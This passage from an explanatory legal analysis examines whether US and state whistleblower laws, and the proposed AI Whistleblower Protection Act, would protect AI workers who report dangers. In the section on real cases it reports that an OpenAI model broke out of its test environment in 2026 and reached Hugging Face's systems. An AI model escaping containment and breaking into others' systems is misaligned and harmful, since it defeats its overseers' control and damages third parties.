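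SB 53 also limits the channels for disclosure. It protects covered employees who go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, but it gives no right to talk to a reporter. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, two lawyers who represent whistleblowers, overstated the law's reach when they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that it bars confidentiality agreements that would keep employees from speaking publicly.

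Ronickher and Rothberg have a stronger argument about remedies. SB 53 provides for attorney's fees and court orders, but unlike other California whistleblower laws, it does not explicitly let a worker recover lost income or compensation for emotional distress. Those other laws remain available, so an employee who can also show a suspected violation isn't limited to SB 53's remedies.

The procedure favors workers who qualify. A worker only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

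Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An executive accused in a report doesn't get to see it.

### New York, Illinois and the laws of 2027

The hypothetical employee has the best case in New York. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. Section 740 of its Labor Law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Crippled infrastructure plausibly meets that standard, and the law covers reports to a federal agency. The employee would normally have to try to alert a supervisor first, but the law excuses this in several situations, including when the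 supervisor already knows and won't fix the problem.

Like New York's law, Illinois's general whistleblower act now covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, under an amendment that took effect in January 2025. The two laws offer little protection to employees who work in San Francisco.

This is how the five laws apply to the example, with the lie and the danger taken separately:

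| Law | Employee reports the false statements | Employee reports only the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Covered at a listed company, if the employee reasonably suspects fraud | Not covered |
| Dodd-Frank | Covered only if the employee told the SEC of a possible securities violation | Not covered |
| California's general statute | Probably covered, more clearly since SB 53 | Not covered unless the danger also breaks a law |
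| SB 53's own terms | Covered for safety staff if the lie violates SB 53 | Probably not covered, because the harm is too small and a human directs the attack |
| New York Labor Law | Probably covered | Covered if the danger is substantial and specific |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report serious incidents, and it lets members of the public report incidents too. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described anti-retaliation terms in the bill as it stood that May, but the legislature seems to have dropped them from the final law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the act creates no private right of action, so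 a fired worker can't sue under it.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main new requirement is that large frontier developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

These laws help whistleblowers mostly indirectly. Each new duty to publish, report or submit to an audit is one a company can violate, and employees in most states can already report violations. Every such law weakens but does not refute NWC's third premise, that serious AI dangers may be legal, because the new laws mainly require companies to be open about dangers and rarely forbid them.

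In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. Anyone with inside knowledge can use the portal confidentially or anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Her alert named no company or investigation. James will be able to sue companies under the RAISE Act, and can already act under the state's data-security law and broader powers over fraud, hacking and privacy. In November she announced a dedicated unit that will enforce the new requirements for developers from January, according to the same site's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

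The portal gives workers a place to report, but it adds no new protection if their employer finds out. An employer could still identify an anonymous worker if, for example, only four people had seen the test results. For a safety employee in California, SB 53 protects reports to that state's attorney general. A report to James would have to rely on the general statute, which requires a suspected violation of law.

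### Two real cases

NWC's argument is hardest to answer when an employee warns the government about a danger that has not yet caused harm. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body.

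It is fair to call the employee's legal protection "unclear," though in California even that may overstate it. Before the breakout, the employee had no lie to report and arguably no violation. A model that evades its developer's control is one of SB 53's three kinds of incident, but the employee would also have needed to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Even in New York, a company could argue that breaking into another firm's computers doesn't endanger public health or safety.

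Another case from Sayidali and colleagues involves a concern that probably falls below SB 53's threshold. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and gave a different reason, which she denies. A chatbot is unlikely to harm children in a single incident with more than 50 casualties, so a worker with such a concern would need to find a law that the product broke.

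### What a stock-market listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley covers more of the AI industry than it did in 2024. SpaceX, which also competes in AI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's employees therefore gained the act's protection only in November.

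OpenAI, the company at the center of the 2024 dispute, is still outside the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main federal law that could protect its staff when they report fraud to an agency other than the SEC. The act covers companies that have registered securities or have a duty to file reports with the SEC. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June, as Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, but a confidential draft doesn't register any securities. Sam Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, and that it would be ill-advised to do so "given everything happening with safety." Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, put the likely date at 2027 or later.

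Safety statements carry more legal weight once a company is publicly listed, because it describes its risks to investors in formal filings. A listed company that markets itself partly on safety has more to lose if those statements prove false. If the hypothetical company were Anthropic, the employee could report the misrepresented tests to any federal agency as suspected securities fraud.

The company would probably reply that the misstatement wasn't important to investors. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that Anthropic was on track for a valuation of $2 trillion, and tens of millions of dollars in damage is tiny by comparison. The employee could answer that a cyberattack traced to the company's model would cost it far more in lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. That belief is reasonable, as the act requires.

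But Sarbanes-Oxley, like Rule 21F-17(a), doesn't cover a warning that is only about danger. Public listings will therefore mostly help whistleblowers at companies that lie, and will do very little for those whose companies are open about taking reckless risks.

### How much of NWC's claim holds

The first two premises are correct. Federal protection in the private sector is piecemeal, and as of December 2026 no federal statute is written specifically for AI workers. The third premise is still correct, but less fully than in 2024, because states have begun to make some kinds of concealment illegal.

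The conclusion holds for workers outside New York and Illinois who report a danger that breaks no law and who either aren't on a safety team in California or can't show a risk on SB 53's scale. They make up a large share of the people who build frontier models, but the conclusion is too broad for AI workers in general. Smulison mentions neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor any state law, so a reader could wrongly think that an Anthropic employee who reports securities fraud, or an OpenAI employee in New York who reports a serious danger to public safety, has no protection.

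NWC could make a stronger argument from how uneven the existing protections are. Two colleagues who give the same warning about the same model can have different rights because one works in New York and the other in San Francisco, or because one has risk assessment in their job description. Few people could work out their rights without a lawyer, and someone who isn't sure will often keep quiet. The state protections may not last, either. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block state regulation of AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

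## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the effort to pass it, 2025 to 2026

The AIWPA would give AI workers in every state the same basic protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it as S. 1792 on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists five cosponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. Grassley and Schatz had both questioned OpenAI about its employment agreements in 2024. In the announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Coons gave a broader reason for the bill, saying that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers or the public do.

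### Who could report, and what

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays such a person for work, so the bill would reach beyond AI companies. A hospital employee who reported a dangerous diagnostic model could qualify, as could an engineer at OpenAI.

The bill protects two kinds of report. The first is about an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a system at or beyond the current state of the art. The term covers theft, not what a model might do. The 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems would not fit easily, because nobody acquired the model. But the bar for reporting a possible theft is low, since the lapse only has to be one that "could potentially allow" it,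 and the bill sets no minimum amount of harm.

The second kind of report is about an "AI violation", which can be either of two things:

- Any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it.
- Any "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger from AI, provided that the danger is substantial and specific and threatens national security or the public's health or safety.

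NWC's case for the bill rests mainly on the second of these, because it doesn't require that a law was broken. It also lacks SB 53's high threshold of harm and covers all of a company's workers, not just its safety staff.

The bill protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation, even if the worker turns out to be wrong. The National Whistleblower Center's campaign page describes this as a belief held in good faith, which is slightly too broad. A worker could honestly hold a belief that no sensible colleague would share, and that belief would not meet the bill's standard.

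Workers could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also go to a supervisor, or to someone else at the company who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill doesn't require the agency to be federal, so a report to New York's attorney general might count. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for two AI policy groups, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend naming state regulators expressly and covering violations of state AI laws. As written, the bill would not protect an engineer for reporting a breach of California's SB 53 unless the breach also involved a federal violation or a substantial danger, although California law might protect the engineer.

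### The complaint and its deadline

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, which would follow the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law. The burden of proof would favor the worker in the same way as under SB 53. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, and the worker had not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

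NWC's summary of the bill is mostly accurate but seriously wrong about deadlines. NWC says whistleblowers have "a minimum of three years" to file a claim, and praises this for letting them find a new job before they start a public legal fight. But the bill's long time limits apply only to the lawsuit, and a worker must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, and the aviation procedures it borrows allow only 90 days from the retaliation, half the 180 days that Sarbanes-Oxley allows. A worker who spent a year looking for a job would probably lose the claim, unless a court decided that the bill had not borrowed this deadline too.

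The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the important facts, and in any case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as giving the worker whichever of the first two limits ends later, although the bill doesn't say so explicitly. On that reading, every worker has at least six years to sue, rather than three. If either limit can bar the suit by itself, a worker who learned the facts in the fifth year would have only one year left. The ten-year limit supports Gitau and colleagues' reading, because it would have no purpose if nobody could sue after six years.

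These numbers match the limits in Dodd-Frank, under which workers can go straight to court. They make much less difference in a bill that sends workers to the Labor Department first. Congress could fix the problem by adding one sentence that sets a longer deadline for the complaint.

### What a successful worker would get

A worker who won a case would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Someone who lost a year's salary of $300,000 would receive $600,000 plus interest. But back pay normally covers only what the worker lost, so an engineer hired by a competitor the next month would gain little from the doubling.

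NWC says that double back pay serves a similar purpose to punitive damages, which the bill doesn't provide. That may be true for a small employer, but it seems unlikely for a leading AI company, for which $600,000 is a trivial sum. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 percent of an organization's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also propose criminal penalties, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

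They also propose letting courts order relief as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. The bill may already do this in part, since the aviation procedures let the Labor Department order reinstatement while the employer contests its findings.

Finally, no contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration before they sought relief. Without this protection, disputes in the industry might stay private.

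### NWC's campaign

The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) endorsed the bill on the day Grassley introduced it. In NWC's *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Kohn called the bill an "urgently needed law" and condemned companies that rush unsafe technology to market at the expense of national security. NWC also wrote to thank Grassley and asked its supporters to contact Congress.

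On June 10, 2025, NWC and 21 other groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. The committee has jurisdiction over the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The signatories included the National Employment Law Project, the National Consumers League and the Secure AI Project. NWC had not worked with such a broad coalition in 2010. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a summary of the bill by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reported that the letter cited retaliation, NDAs and a chilling effect on insiders.

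Some of the bill's other support has links to KKC. Sophie Luskin, who analyzed the bill at Princeton, had been the firm's press contact. That may explain why the Princeton post shares sentences with the NWC and KKC pages, and it is a reason not to treat the post as fully independent.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto argues for the bill mainly from precedent, comparing it to the whistleblower provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Food Safety Modernization Act and the Taxpayer First Act, among others. An article in the National Law Review also recommends the Taxpayer First Act as a model and notes that Congress passed recent laws of this kind unanimously or without controversy. The argument works well for the bill's procedures, such as the right to a jury trial, but not for the "failure to appropriately respond" wording, which Gitau and colleagues call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law.

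KKC also points out on its page that whistleblower tips led to around 70 percent of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. This is poor evidence for the AIWPA because those whistleblowers could collect a share of the money, which the bill would not allow AI whistleblowers to do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, spoke at NWC's National Whistleblower Day event in 2025. According to Smulison, he warned that whoever controlled superintelligent AI, meaning systems better than the best humans at everything, might end up controlling the world. His experience is a good argument for the bill, but the danger he described would be one of the hardest to report under it, because he was describing where the whole industry was heading, not a specific danger from one company's system.

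NWC continued the campaign in 2026 with a letter drive aimed at senators, and in October its home page still listed the AIWPA first among its campaigns. The bill has shown little sign of progress in committee. LegisLetter's bill tracker *S. 1792* showed six cosponsors in June 2026, one more than it started with. Only one of the six sat on the 23-member committee, and the Senate had taken no action on the bill since sending it there.

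### Dangers that have not happened yet

The bill's requirement that a danger be "specific" is meant to keep it from protecting speculation. Almost any powerful model could do harm under some circumstances, and employers may worry that a worker could avoid being fired by predicting a disaster. Courts have interpreted the word for decades in cases brought by federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Dangers that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions don't qualify.

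Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. That helps an evaluator whose test results show that a model can carry out cyberattacks, but it does much less for someone warning that a future model might escape human control. If courts applied the federal-employee cases to AI, the bill would mostly protect people with concrete evidence about a particular system, which seems a reasonable limit.

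The "failure to appropriately respond" wording is a bigger problem. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, the company adds safeguards that employees think are easy to circumvent. If the company then fired the evaluator who reported the danger, it could argue that the safeguards were an appropriate response, so the report was not protected. Gitau and colleagues warn that employers could use even a cosmetic response this way, and that courts would need years to settle what "appropriate" means. They want Congress to delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

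The claim that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response goes too far. The reasonable-belief test applies to the whole definition, so the whistleblower would only need good grounds for thinking that the safeguards were inadequate. Another problem with the phrase is that the first employee to notice a danger usually tells a supervisor before the company has had any chance to respond, when there may not yet be a failure to report. NWC wants the law to produce early warnings, but on a strict reading the earliest ones could go unprotected. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems.

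### Contracts, equity and outside testers

In August 2026, Sayidali and two colleagues, who had written the July analysis with a fourth person, identified three gaps they thought Congress should close before passing any AI whistleblower law.

Their first concern is that the bill helps only people who have already spoken. It makes an NDA unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it doesn't forbid companies from writing one. In a report that March, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that employees may still keep quiet if they don't know that an NDA is unenforceable. Rule 21F-17(a) deals with this problem for securities violations by making the silencing agreement itself an offense. KKC could therefore complain about OpenAI's contracts in 2024 without showing that OpenAI had punished anyone. The AIWPA would not allow a similar complaint about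 a contract that discouraged safety warnings. Surprisingly, NWC overlooks this weakness, even though it grew out of a dispute over an NDA. Its summary suggests that the bill's ban on waivers extends to forcing workers to sign restrictive NDAs, but the bill only stops such agreements from taking away the rights it creates.

The bill may not fully protect equity, which makes up much of the pay at leading AI companies. Employees of private companies often can sell their shares only in sales that the company controls, so the company can punish them without cutting their salary. The bill bans discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment. A court could well apply that to canceled equity, but it might still decide that the value of private shares was too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that explicitly lists equity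 clawbacks as a form of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want similar protection for immigration status, since workers on visas may have even more to lose.

The third gap affects people who test AI systems but are not on the developer's payroll. If an AI company cut off an unpaid academic's access to its model after an embarrassing finding, the academic would have no claim under the bill. The bill would protect researchers at independent evaluation organizations from punishment by their own employer, but not by the AI company whose model they had tested. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement. That would cover most formal evaluations, but not researchers who test public models on their own initiative.

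### The press, trade secrets and awards

The bill doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public. Gitau and colleagues would allow them when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked companies for something similar in 2024. The case for an exception is stronger in AI than in aviation, because an agency that receives a warning about a legal but dangerous model may have no power to act on it. The argument against one is that a company can't take back a trade secret once it's published, and a public description of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it.

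Trade secrets are less of a problem when a worker goes to the government. The AIWPA protects only a "lawful act", so it doesn't cover stealing documents. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. That Act doesn't clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and the AIWPA doesn't settle the question. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than California's law because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

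The bill offers no whistleblower awards. The National Whistleblower Center explains that Congress typically creates awards when it sets overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. The government also usually collects nothing from a company that has broken no law, so it would have no money to share with a whistleblower. Awards could make sense if Congress set safety rules with large fines. For now, an AI worker can seek an award only under an existing program, such as the SEC's.

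### From committee to the defense bill

With S. 1792 stuck in committee, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covered contractors, though they credited the amendment with extending protection to that group.

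The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists it as amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill, and notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table". This means that senators could call it up later, not that the Senate had rejected it. It was one of more than 200 amendments to the bill that senators submitted that day.

The Senate then failed, by a vote of 50 to 46, to bring S. 4784 to the floor, POGO (2026) reported on September 18. The House had passed its own version by 216 to 212 in July. POGO expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only the Senate committee's text, which would leave out amendments awaiting floor debate. Negotiators can still add unrelated measures to the final defense bill, and often do, but amendment 6115 would need support from the leaders of those talks.

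Obernolte, the AIWPA's sponsor in the House, has also worked on a much larger proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). This discussion draft from June includes sections on retaliation against AI whistleblowers, transparency, and independent audits. Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats who questioned OpenAI in August 2024, also published the draft on her website. Sayidali and colleagues find that the draft shares the main strengths of Grassley's bill, including the reasonable-belief test and the ban on forced arbitration, but they consider the AIWPA stronger.

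The draft could divide the AIWPA's supporters because it includes a part on "federalization", and whistleblower groups have opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that preemption would eliminate safety standards that states had adopted because Congress had not acted. If the final version overrode laws like SB 53, workers could gain federal protection from retaliation but lose some of the rules whose violation they can now report.

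The AIWPA had not become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Grassley or another member could reintroduce the AIWPA, but it would get a new number, go back to committee and need its cosponsors to sign on again. The sponsor could also correct the 90-day deadline and delete the "failure to appropriately respond" wording in the new version.
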